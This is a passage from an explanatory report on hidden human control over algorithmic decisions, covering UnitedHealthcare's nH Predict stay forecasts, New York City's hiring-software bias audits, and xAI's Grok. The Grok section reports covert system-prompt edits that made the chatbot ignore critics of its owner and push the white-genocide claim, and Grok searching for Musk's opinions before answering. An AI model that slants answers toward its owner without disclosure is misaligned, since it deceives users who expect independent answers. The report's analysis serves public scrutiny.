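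A forecast like this is useful because a family can arrange help and order safety equipment in time if it knows that a patient will probably come home in about two weeks. But the forecast is based on how long other patients stayed, which is not quite the same as how long they needed care. If some of them left because an insurer stopped paying, their shorter stays will have lowered the estimate for the next patient.

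UnitedHealth Group says that the forecast reaches naviHealth's staff in the following ways.

| Staff | Number in 2026 | What they may decide | Use of nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of requests for admission | About 460 | Approve, or refer to a doctor | Ran a forecast when referring a request, until May 2023 |
| Care coordinators, who follow patients during a stay | About 1,500 | Approve more days, or refer to a doctor | Plan the patient's discharge and help set dates for reviewing the stay |
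| Medical directors, who are doctors | About 122 | Approve or refuse | None in refusing care |

Even if nobody treats a forecast of 16.6 days as binding, it can affect when the insurer reviews whether to stop paying. On each review date, a coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor who can end it. The company says that coordinators are ultimately responsible for the dates and use their clinical judgement.

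The company's account of admissions is less complete. Its lawyers write that doctors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse an admission. But in the paragraph of sworn testimony they cite, the witness says only that reviewers used to run a forecast when they referred a request to a doctor, and that naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023. Staff therefore produced forecasts for about four years for the requests that a doctor might refuse, and the witness does not say what the doctors did with them.

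### How a target turns a forecast into a rule

The most serious allegation is that the coordinators' managers pressured them to follow the algorithm's projections. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that internal documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT showed managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter dates the goal to 2023 and says that staff who missed it risked discipline. The lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the forecast, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

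The allegation rests largely on reporting by one outlet, STAT, although that reporting drew on the company's own documents. The original complaint cites STAT on the discipline of staff, and the Senate report relies on it for its statement about performance goals.

Suppose nH Predict forecasts 20 days of care for each of five similar patients, who need exactly 20 days on average. One per cent of 20 days is less than five hours, so a coordinator who had to meet the goal for every patient would have to end payment on day 20. Patients who recover sooner would go home anyway, so the cutoff would affect only those who still need care.

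| Patient | Days needed | Days paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Greta | 12 | 12 |
| Hugo | 16 | 16 |
| Ines | 19 | 19 |
| Jonas | 23 | 20 |
| Karim | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 17.4 |

Jonas loses three days of care and Karim loses ten, although the forecast was as accurate as an average can be. The average stay also falls to 17.4 days. If the company added these stays to its database and based its next forecast on them, it would predict 17.4 days for the next five such patients. The same goal would then reduce their average stay to about 16 days. It is not publicly known whether naviHealth updates its data this way.

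The goal would be less harmful if it applied to a coordinator's average across patients, but InsuranceNewsNet's summary doesn't specify whether it does. The five patients need 20 days on average, so their coordinator could meet an average goal without cutting anyone's care. But if the next five were sicker and needed 22 days on average, the coordinator would have to cut nine days in total, all from patients still in the facility.

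Nobody can predict to within five hours when a patient will recover. If most stays ended that close to the forecast, the most likely explanation would be that staff were making the stays fit it. The patient with the 16.6-day forecast received a refusal on day 17, according to the patient's lawyer. This suggests staff may have done so here, but it is one case, and it happened shortly before naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare.

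The patients' lawyers describe similar experiences in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Morbey and colleagues, 2026). UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Gene Lokken's care after about 19 days, Glennette Kell's after about 14 and Darlene Buckner's after about eight. It stopped paying during four admissions of Frank Perry, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. These figures show that the company often stopped paying within three weeks, but they would be much better evidence alongside each patient's forecast.

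### The rise in refusals

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They found that UnitedHealthcare had become much more likely to refuse requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay).

| Requests for approval in advance | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
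| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Regulators could not have seen this change in the figures insurers had to report, because those figures combined all types of care. The subcommittee also notes that 2022 was the first full year that naviHealth managed post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members.

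The timing alone does not show that nH Predict was responsible. These figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas the dispute about targets concerns how long patients stay. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software. Staff refused more requests during early tests of one model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed review. The company attributed this to reviewers finding evidence they had previously missed. The subcommittee considered the figures troubling whether software or human discretion had produced them.

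Spending fewer days in a facility may not always harm patients. The Senate report acknowledges that some studies found equal or better results for Medicare Advantage members, such as fewer returns to hospital, even though they used less post-acute care. Most of these studies used data from 2018 or earlier, before the sharp rise in refusals.

### What successful appeals show

Posts on social media have said that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. If both figures are right, then out of 10,000 refusals, 20 people appealed and 18 won, and nobody re-examined the other 9,980 refusals.

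The 18 successful appeals show that the company's first decisions were unreliable in the cases people challenged. As with Australia's reviews, the 90% figure is not an error rate for all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal if they have strong cases or relatives with time to help. Some may also win because their doctor sends records that were missing the first time. Even a plainly wrong refusal would not prove that the forecast caused it.

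Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers or outside reviewers reversed about 10 of every 100 refusals.

The inspector general of the federal health department took a more reliable approach and examined a sample of refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. In that sample, 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. That is far below 80%, but both results can be true if patients appealed most of the wrong refusals and few of the correct ones. The sample covered many insurers and types of care, so it does not give an error rate for nH Predict. However, the inspector general found that post-acute care was among the areas where wrongful refusals were most likely.

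A low appeal rate also limits what wrong refusals cost the insurer. By the lawsuit's figures, an insurer could lose nearly every appeal and still avoid paying in more than 99% of the cases it refused. But Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, still needed care, and his family paid for it for nearly a year, until he died. The Star Tribune reports that the plaintiffs' costs were as high as $70,000.

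In December 2022, a working group at UnitedHealthcare discussed using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, partly by collecting better medical information at the start. The Senate report suggests that the company may have been more interested in likely appeals than in wrong refusals overall. The emails are consistent with either explanation. But if an insurer corrected only the refusals it expected patients to appeal, its reversal rate would fall while patients who never appeal continued to lose care they were entitled to.

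### The rules on individual need

Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare. The main test for covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility is whether the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only there. Medicare pays for at most 100 days.

The federal agency that runs Medicare tightened its rules for insurers in 2023, with some changes taking effect in January 2024. Insurers may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. They may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet Medicare's criteria for that setting.

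The test does not depend on how long similar patients stayed. If Karim still needs daily rehabilitation on day 21 and cannot get it at home, the insurer should go on paying, however accurate its forecast was for people like him. But what he could manage at home is partly a matter of judgement, and the inspector general found that insurers had sometimes wrongly said home care would be enough. A forecast could influence that judgement without appearing in the reasons given for it.

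### The lawsuit so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealthcare had promised members in writing that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. The court will examine whether they did, but not whether each patient was medically entitled to more care.

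The company wanted to limit the evidence to how it used nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins on 9 March, required much broader disclosure. The company had to hand over documents about the tool's goals and expected benefits, name the people who designed it, and disclose what its internal AI review board had said about it. It also had to produce records going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who handle post-acute care. Those records could confirm or refute STAT's account of the targets.

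InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company got an extra month, until 29 April, after saying that records going back nearly nine years were hard to collect. In August it asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The patients argue that members paid too much for their insurance because the company used nH Predict to refuse claims. *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company could have raised this defence in 2023.

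The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the new defence on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to submit their expert evidence. The parties were still preparing for a decision on whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members. Humana, which has used naviHealth since 2017, faces a separate class action over the same tool.

### Why it is hard to see who decided

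A company can often protect a commercial model as a trade secret, which can prevent a patient from checking which past patients the model used for comparison or whether it considered a particular illness. UnitedHealth Group did not need that protection here because Elkins agreed with it that the data, rules and source code behind nH Predict were irrelevant to a contract dispute. The patients may therefore learn what the designers wanted the tool to achieve without learning why it predicted a particular number of days.

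The staff's performance records are probably more useful than the source code for finding out who held power over the decision. The code could show how the software arrived at 16.6 days, but not that a manager had told staff to treat that number as a limit.

The company's structure is a further obstacle. A member has a contract with UnitedHealthcare, but the coordinator and the doctor work for naviHealth, which sits in another part of UnitedHealth Group. The company also changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, and nH Predict was once called LiveSafe. There are ordinary business reasons for using a specialist subsidiary, but a patient who complains to the insurer may not know that another company reviewed the stay or who set that company's goals.

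Finally, a doctor makes the refusal official. A coordinator can truthfully say that only doctors refuse care, and a doctor can say that they applied Medicare's criteria to the case. But the doctor sees only the cases that staff refer. If managers pressed coordinators to keep stays close to the forecast, those managers influenced which patients a doctor considered and when, even though they didn't sign the refusals.

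Australia's government defended its algorithm as a consistent way to decide, whereas UnitedHealth Group plays down its software and emphasises its doctors. Rubel and colleagues' definition of agency laundering can also cover this, because an organisation can attribute its decisions to a person as easily as to a machine. If STAT's account is right, the company is presenting its managers' decisions as the independent judgement of its doctors, but if the doctors do decide each case on its merits, the company is telling the truth.

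The company's records could help show which is the case. Its account would be much more credible if coordinators and doctors regularly approved stays well beyond the predicted day, and hard to believe if coordinators referred most cases just before that day and the doctors almost always refused.

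## Grok and the views of its owner

Someone who asks a chatbot about an election may never suspect that anyone influenced the answer, whereas a patient whose insurer stops paying at least knows that somebody made a decision. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an unusually well-documented case, partly because xAI lets outsiders read many of its instructions. The company describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", but since February 2025 users have found it ignoring sources that criticised Musk and searching for his opinions before answering.

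### Where a developer can shape the answers

A language model is first trained on a huge collection of writing, from which it learns to continue text. In its study *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the American think tank Brookings notes that Reddit and Wikipedia supply much of this writing, and considers this one reason most chatbots lean left. The developer then has people or other AI models grade the model's answers, and trains it to produce more answers like those that scored well. When someone uses the finished chatbot, the model receives the question along with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. If the chatbot searches the web, the results are added to the same text, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of all of it.

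| Stage | What the developer chooses | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text the model learns from | A general description at most |
| Grading | Who or what grades the answers, and by what standard | Sometimes the standard, rarely the graders or their scores |
| System prompt | Instructions that accompany every question | The text, if the developer publishes it or the chatbot repeats it |
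| Search | Which sources the chatbot can consult and how it ranks them | The links and sometimes the search terms, but not the ranking |

Retraining a model takes time and money, but a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and affect the answer to every user's next question. By contrast, Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT about the humanities grants affected only one list, and lawyers later found the answers in a spreadsheet.

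The Independent reports that, according to the researcher Shayne Longpre, Grok 3 drew on media outlets and popular posts on X, Musk's social network, to answer questions about the news. Its choice of sources and the weight it gave them could therefore skew its answers.

But an owner cannot always predict the effect of a source. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI profiles of invented Japanese voters, with 25 variations in policy views, and recorded which of eleven parties the models recommended across 36,300 observations. According to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, adding a search of X made the recommendations more left-wing, the opposite of what American politics on X would suggest. The researchers also warn about models that retrieve articles from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classify it as ordinary news media. People who write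 material that a chatbot can find therefore have some power over its answers, even without the developer's help.

### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He also argued that the system had worked, because users could read the prompt and object.

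His argument has some force, since few people would have found the line if xAI had kept its prompts secret. The explanation about the employee may also be true. If so, the employee controlled the change and is not what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But xAI had let one person alter the answers of a widely used chatbot without anyone else's approval, and the company is responsible for that whoever typed the line. The employee also apparently thought protecting Musk from criticism would help, so an owner whose preferences are well known may not need to give an order.

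The second incident, which was much more noticeable, began on 14 May 2025. In replies on X, Grok started bringing up the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a "white genocide", even when users had asked about something else. xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or give a motive.

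Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* considers the incident alongside Musk's posts about South Africa. The resemblance is a reason to ask whether he was involved but doesn't show that he was, since an employee could have wanted to please him or shared his opinion. Platformer also notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender people.

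xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff watch for problems around the clock. The fault had lasted only hours, largely because it was so clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted far longer, because the people asking would have had no reason to find the subject odd.

### Musk's complaints and Grok's searches

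Musk also asked for changes openly. In June 2025, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly" than violence by the left, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. In July he apologised for an answer that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and wrote that he would "fix in the morning". Brookings reports that he released a new version the next day, which named low birth rates instead.

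By early July, xAI had instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Around the same time, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily removed the instruction about political incorrectness.

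A few days later, users of the new Grok 4 found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. *Grok* (Willison, 2025) describes a test with the prompt "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict ..." The chatbot displayed its reasoning as it worked. It searched the web for Musk's position, then searched X for his posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza", and answered "Israel". The Decoder (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and US immigration.

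Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, did not think xAI had told Grok to do this. Grok readily displayed its system prompt, which did not mention Musk's opinions. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and that its reasoning therefore turned to Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several general searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user asked the original question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements, then answer "Palestine". These trials show that the behaviour occurred, but there were too few to show how common it was.

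On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. It said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If both explanations are right, the owner's views reached users without any instruction to include them. *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, in the Journal, distinguishes this from Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok less "woke". The effect on a user who wanted an independent answer would be similar in both cases. Even if neither xAI nor Musk intended this, xAI had built the model and was the only party able to correct it for everyone.

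Willison (2025) records that xAI also told Grok that month not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. This was a sensible way to stop Grok from repeating the "MechaHitler" joke when asked for its surname. But it also makes Grok less likely to use what journalists and researchers have found when someone asks about its past conduct.

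### What the published prompts leave out

xAI publishes prompts for its chat assistant and for the Grok account on X in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* shows the repository still listed in May 2026. Other developers have been less open about some of their products. In August 2025, for example, Willison (2025) found signs that GPT-5 had a hidden system prompt even when programmers supplied their own.

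A published prompt is useful only if it is the one the company is using. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts, it blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that this text did not appear in the history of xAI's public prompt repository. xAI was updating the repository by hand, so it could have forgotten to publish the change. He recommends that every change to the live prompt appear there automatically, which would also prevent the company from leaving out an embarrassing one.

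The same article shows how uncertain outside inspection can be. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, seemed to refuse to reveal its prompt. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness, then added that the website might have failed to display the text. He also thought that a prompt Grok 4 Heavy had shown one user might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search. Asking a chatbot for its instructions is therefore a poor substitute for getting them from the company.

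Even a complete set of prompts would not show what a model had learned from its training data or from grading. Researchers can look for that by testing the model's internals, which readers cannot do from the GitHub page.

### How far the answers moved

Reporters at the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using its published system prompts from different dates. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok would not say without "neutral statistics" whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. After the July changes, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

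By 11 July, the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The system prompt therefore had a powerful but imprecise effect on Grok's politics.

The reporters also tested a version for businesses that ran without xAI's political instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. If the underlying model was the same, this is good evidence that the slant in the public version came mostly from the prompt, which xAI's staff could change at any time.

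Calling Grok simply right-wing would still be too crude. The Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the 62-question Political Compass Test since earlier testing, but its answers to a 16-question Pew Research quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". The researchers acknowledge that such quizzes oversimplify political beliefs, and people rarely ask a chatbot to fill one in.

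Before Sweden's 2026 election, Swedish researchers tested six models on more realistic tasks. They had the models write about 107 political issues, using 77 kinds of task such as opinion pieces and social media posts. They then classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no model clearly supported one party, though Grok was the outlier on migration, crime and gender.

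The other five included DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, so on these issues the company behind a model mattered more than its country. This might not hold for questions about the Chinese government. The study's "middle" is also Swedish. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) explains that Sweden's parties range from a left party that wants an extensive welfare state to nationalists who want restrictive immigration, and that an American voter might place the centre somewhere else.

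In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend one candidate in each of 479 American elections. Convovo asked about each election three times, let the models search the web, and told them not to be evasive. The counts below come from figures in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), which uses the group's published data.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
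| Named a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Of the answers that chose between the two main parties, GPT favoured Democrats in 97% and Grok favoured Republicans in 92%. Including refusals and other answers lowers the figures to 75% and 66%, but the two products, which many people use for information, still differ greatly.

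These results came from the interface that programmers use. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so a typical voter would not have received these recommendations. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the effect of search alone is unclear, but the results still show that a company's settings can determine whether people see a political preference.

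Grok also did well in a neutrality test. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI, simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages about Brazil's 2026 election, and four AI models judged whether each chatbot stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can stay neutral when a user presses it to take sides in a long conversation and still favour one party when made to choose. The tests also covered different model versions and countries.

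Less than a year before Convovo's test, a writer at the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended voting Democrat when given sample ballots. The writer's test was informal and Convovo used a different version of Grok, so the difference in results does not show what changed. But someone who decided in 2025 that Grok leaned left, or that it could be trusted to be balanced, would have had little reason to check again.

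### Whether users notice, and whether it matters

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton cites both figures in its study of ChatGPT. Many more people see AI summaries in search results without seeking out a chatbot.

There is evidence that users can see a chatbot as impartial. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Those who used an AI voter guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with voters who used their preferred source of information, they also chose candidates who better matched their policy views and felt less hostile towards the other party.

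The guide drew on nonpartisan data, so the voters' trust was probably deserved. The experiment shows that a chatbot can affect how well people's votes match their opinions, though it does not show how voters would have reacted to a slanted guide. If a company quietly changed the guide's sources, it would start with the trust voters already had in the nonpartisan version.

Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, cite a study in which participants rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas as more balanced, complete and helpful than those of newspaper advice columnists, but still preferred to consult a human about their own problems. Bertina and Shakeri argue that users experience a neutral adviser when no single person is answerable for the advice. They perhaps go too far in presenting this as a feature of the technology, since somebody wrote the instruction in Grok's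 prompt to ignore critics of Musk.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues showed that seeming impartial is not the same as being persuasive. But Brookings cites research showing that chatbots can influence opinions through personalised conversation. A voter who has never heard of the candidates for a local office may have little basis for rejecting a chatbot's recommendation.

A small influence could still matter in a close election. If 200,000 of a region's million voters consulted a chatbot and its slant changed the vote of one in a hundred of them, 2,000 votes would move in the same direction. A newspaper's endorsement might move as many, but everyone can read it and reply to it. A chatbot answers each user privately, so the losing candidate would not know which answers to dispute.

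Slant in ordinary answers may be hard to detect. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 people in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small effect. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

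These results are preliminary and concern a slant towards the user rather than the owner. They do show that checking a chatbot is difficult, because a researcher with a new account may not see what a regular user sees. Users may also be slow to notice a slant that matches their own views, much as officials are less inclined to question advice that fits their prejudices.

### Slanted models and declared viewpoints

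One defence of xAI is that every model has some slant, because training data contain opinions, graders have preferences and even a moderate answer is a political position. Brookings accepts this, citing Stanford researchers who consider perfect neutrality impossible. Convovo's result for GPT also suggests that Grok is not the only partisan model. OpenAI told Fox News in March 2026 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI was describing everyday use and Convovo was forcing a choice, but OpenAI is still responsible for how its model behaves in other products that programmers build with it.

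Asking for neutrality can also give power to whoever defines it. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but its order treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideology. Except in Grok's case, Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots had become more conservative in response to the change of government.

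Slants still differ in how they arise. A developer may inherit one from Reddit without wanting it, and can then measure it, report it and try to reduce it. An owner who changes answers because they annoy him exercises power more directly. Users cannot get a perfectly neutral answer, but that doesn't justify concealing who adjusted it or in which direction.

The other defence is that owners may openly give their products a viewpoint, as newspapers do, and this seems right. Gab, a conservative social network, offers a chatbot called Arya, which rated the Democrats 20 out of 100 and the Republicans 70 when Brookings asked. A user who goes to Gab for political advice can reasonably expect that slant. If the governing party in Dora's region ran a chatbot under its own name, she could discount its answers about care allowances.

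But users cannot always predict a chatbot's answers from its political brand, so a declaration is useful only if it describes the answers and not just the owner. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its quiz answers placed it on the left. It relies on technology from another company, Perplexity.

Musk has been open about his politics and has said that he wants Grok to be closer to his views. In *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026), an xAI spokesperson calls Grok 4.20 the only "non-woke" AI in existence and says the company engineered it "to pursue maximum truth". The first description indicates Grok's political leaning, but the second encourages users to treat that leaning as neutrality. When asked for a yes or no on whether Trump was right to authorise a strike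 on Iran, Grok answered yes. Someone who had heard only the claim about truth could mistake this political judgement for a factual finding.

A viewpoint is properly declared if users can learn whose it is and which subjects it affects before they rely on an answer. The February 2025 instruction fails this test even though anyone could have asked to see the prompt, because someone asking who spread misinformation had no reason to suspect that Grok was leaving out sources about its owner. Readers of a newspaper can allow for its endorsement of a candidate, but not for stories about its owner that the editor dropped. The July instructions to distrust the media come closer to passing, since xAI published them and Musk had announced his complaint. But most users do not read GitHub, and a short notice beside the answer would help them more than a complete archive there.

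## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

xAI could choose which of Grok's instructions to publish. Employers in New York City have less freedom over some of their hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law under which they must have it audited for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. An audit is a structured examination by someone other than the people who run a system. These audits can show that a tool favours one group of applicants over another, but nobody has to disclose who decided what the tool should look for or how high an applicant had to score.

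### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, which an employer uses to screen people for a job or promotion. The computer must have worked out at least part of the formula, including how much each input matters. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define as the employer relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

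A formula like the care agency's would fall outside the law even if an employer used it for hiring, because an analyst chose the weights. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. They point out that the law does not cover weights a person set by hand, even if those weights are deliberately discriminatory. The law therefore leaves out the tools whose weights would be easiest to trace to a person.

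The employer or employment agency that uses the tool is responsible for having it audited, not the vendor that built it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer must still make sure that the audit was done. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

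The employer must publish a summary of the audit results on its website, with the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

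There is no pass mark. An employer can go on using a tool whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the city's rules, 1,390 men apply and 667 go forward, a selection rate of 48%. Of 1,181 women, 555 go forward, or 47%. The women's impact ratio is about 0.98. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a result on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law.

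Auditors must also compare combinations of race and sex, which can reveal a disadvantage that the overall figures hide. In the same example, the tool selected 215 of 412 white men but only 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving these women a ratio of 0.79. Because the group is so small, selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

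The ratio is useful because it measures what happened to people, so nobody has to prove that a manager was prejudiced or get hold of the source code. But it doesn't measure whether the tool can recognise a good worker. Software that chose applicants at random would usually have ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

A bias audit can also miss the effect of the employer's cut-off score. When a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants and compares those shares, but employers often require a score much higher than the median.

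| Score needed | Men who reach it | Women who reach it | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median of 60 | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| 70 | 36 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The audit would report 0.92. If a manager decided to interview only people who scored at least 80, the company would interview twice as many men as women. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. That would show the effect of a cut-off of 80, but not who chose it or why.

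The audit also doesn't have to examine the employer's goal. Another example in the city's rules concerns an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". The white applicants' ratio is 0.58 and the women's is 0.82. The auditor has to calculate these figures, but not find out who decided to hire for culture fit or what they meant by it. The employer also doesn't have to publish how much weight it gives the score, even though that can determine whether the law applies.

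A similar audit of the care agency might find that it approved men and women at the same rate, but Dora would still not know that the finance director had set the cut-off to fit the budget.

### Employers judge whether the law covers them

Suppose a bank and a hospital buy the same hiring tool. The bank gives the tool's score 34% of the weight in hiring decisions, and gives the interview and the applicant's experience 33% each. The hospital gives the interview 34%, and the score and experience 33% each. The law covers the bank, because the score is its most important criterion, but not the hospital. An applicant rejected by both could find an audit of the tool on the bank's website but not on the hospital's.

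These percentages may not describe what recruiters do, either. The experiments on automation bias suggest that someone can follow a score closely while believing it is only one factor among several.

People who knew how the city drafted the law told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had pushed to weaken the definition. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, industry groups asked to keep it, and the city kept it. The test has some merit because it gives employers a reason to rely less on scores. But employers apply it themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the result.

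Auditors may also leave open whether the law covers a tool. In its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), BABL AI examined a tool "as though" the law covered it but declined to say whether it did. BABL AI had used the same wording four months earlier in an audit of another vendor's tool. This caution is reasonable because coverage depends on how each employer uses the tool, but it leaves readers without an answer.

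### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how easily an applicant could find the required information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
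|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

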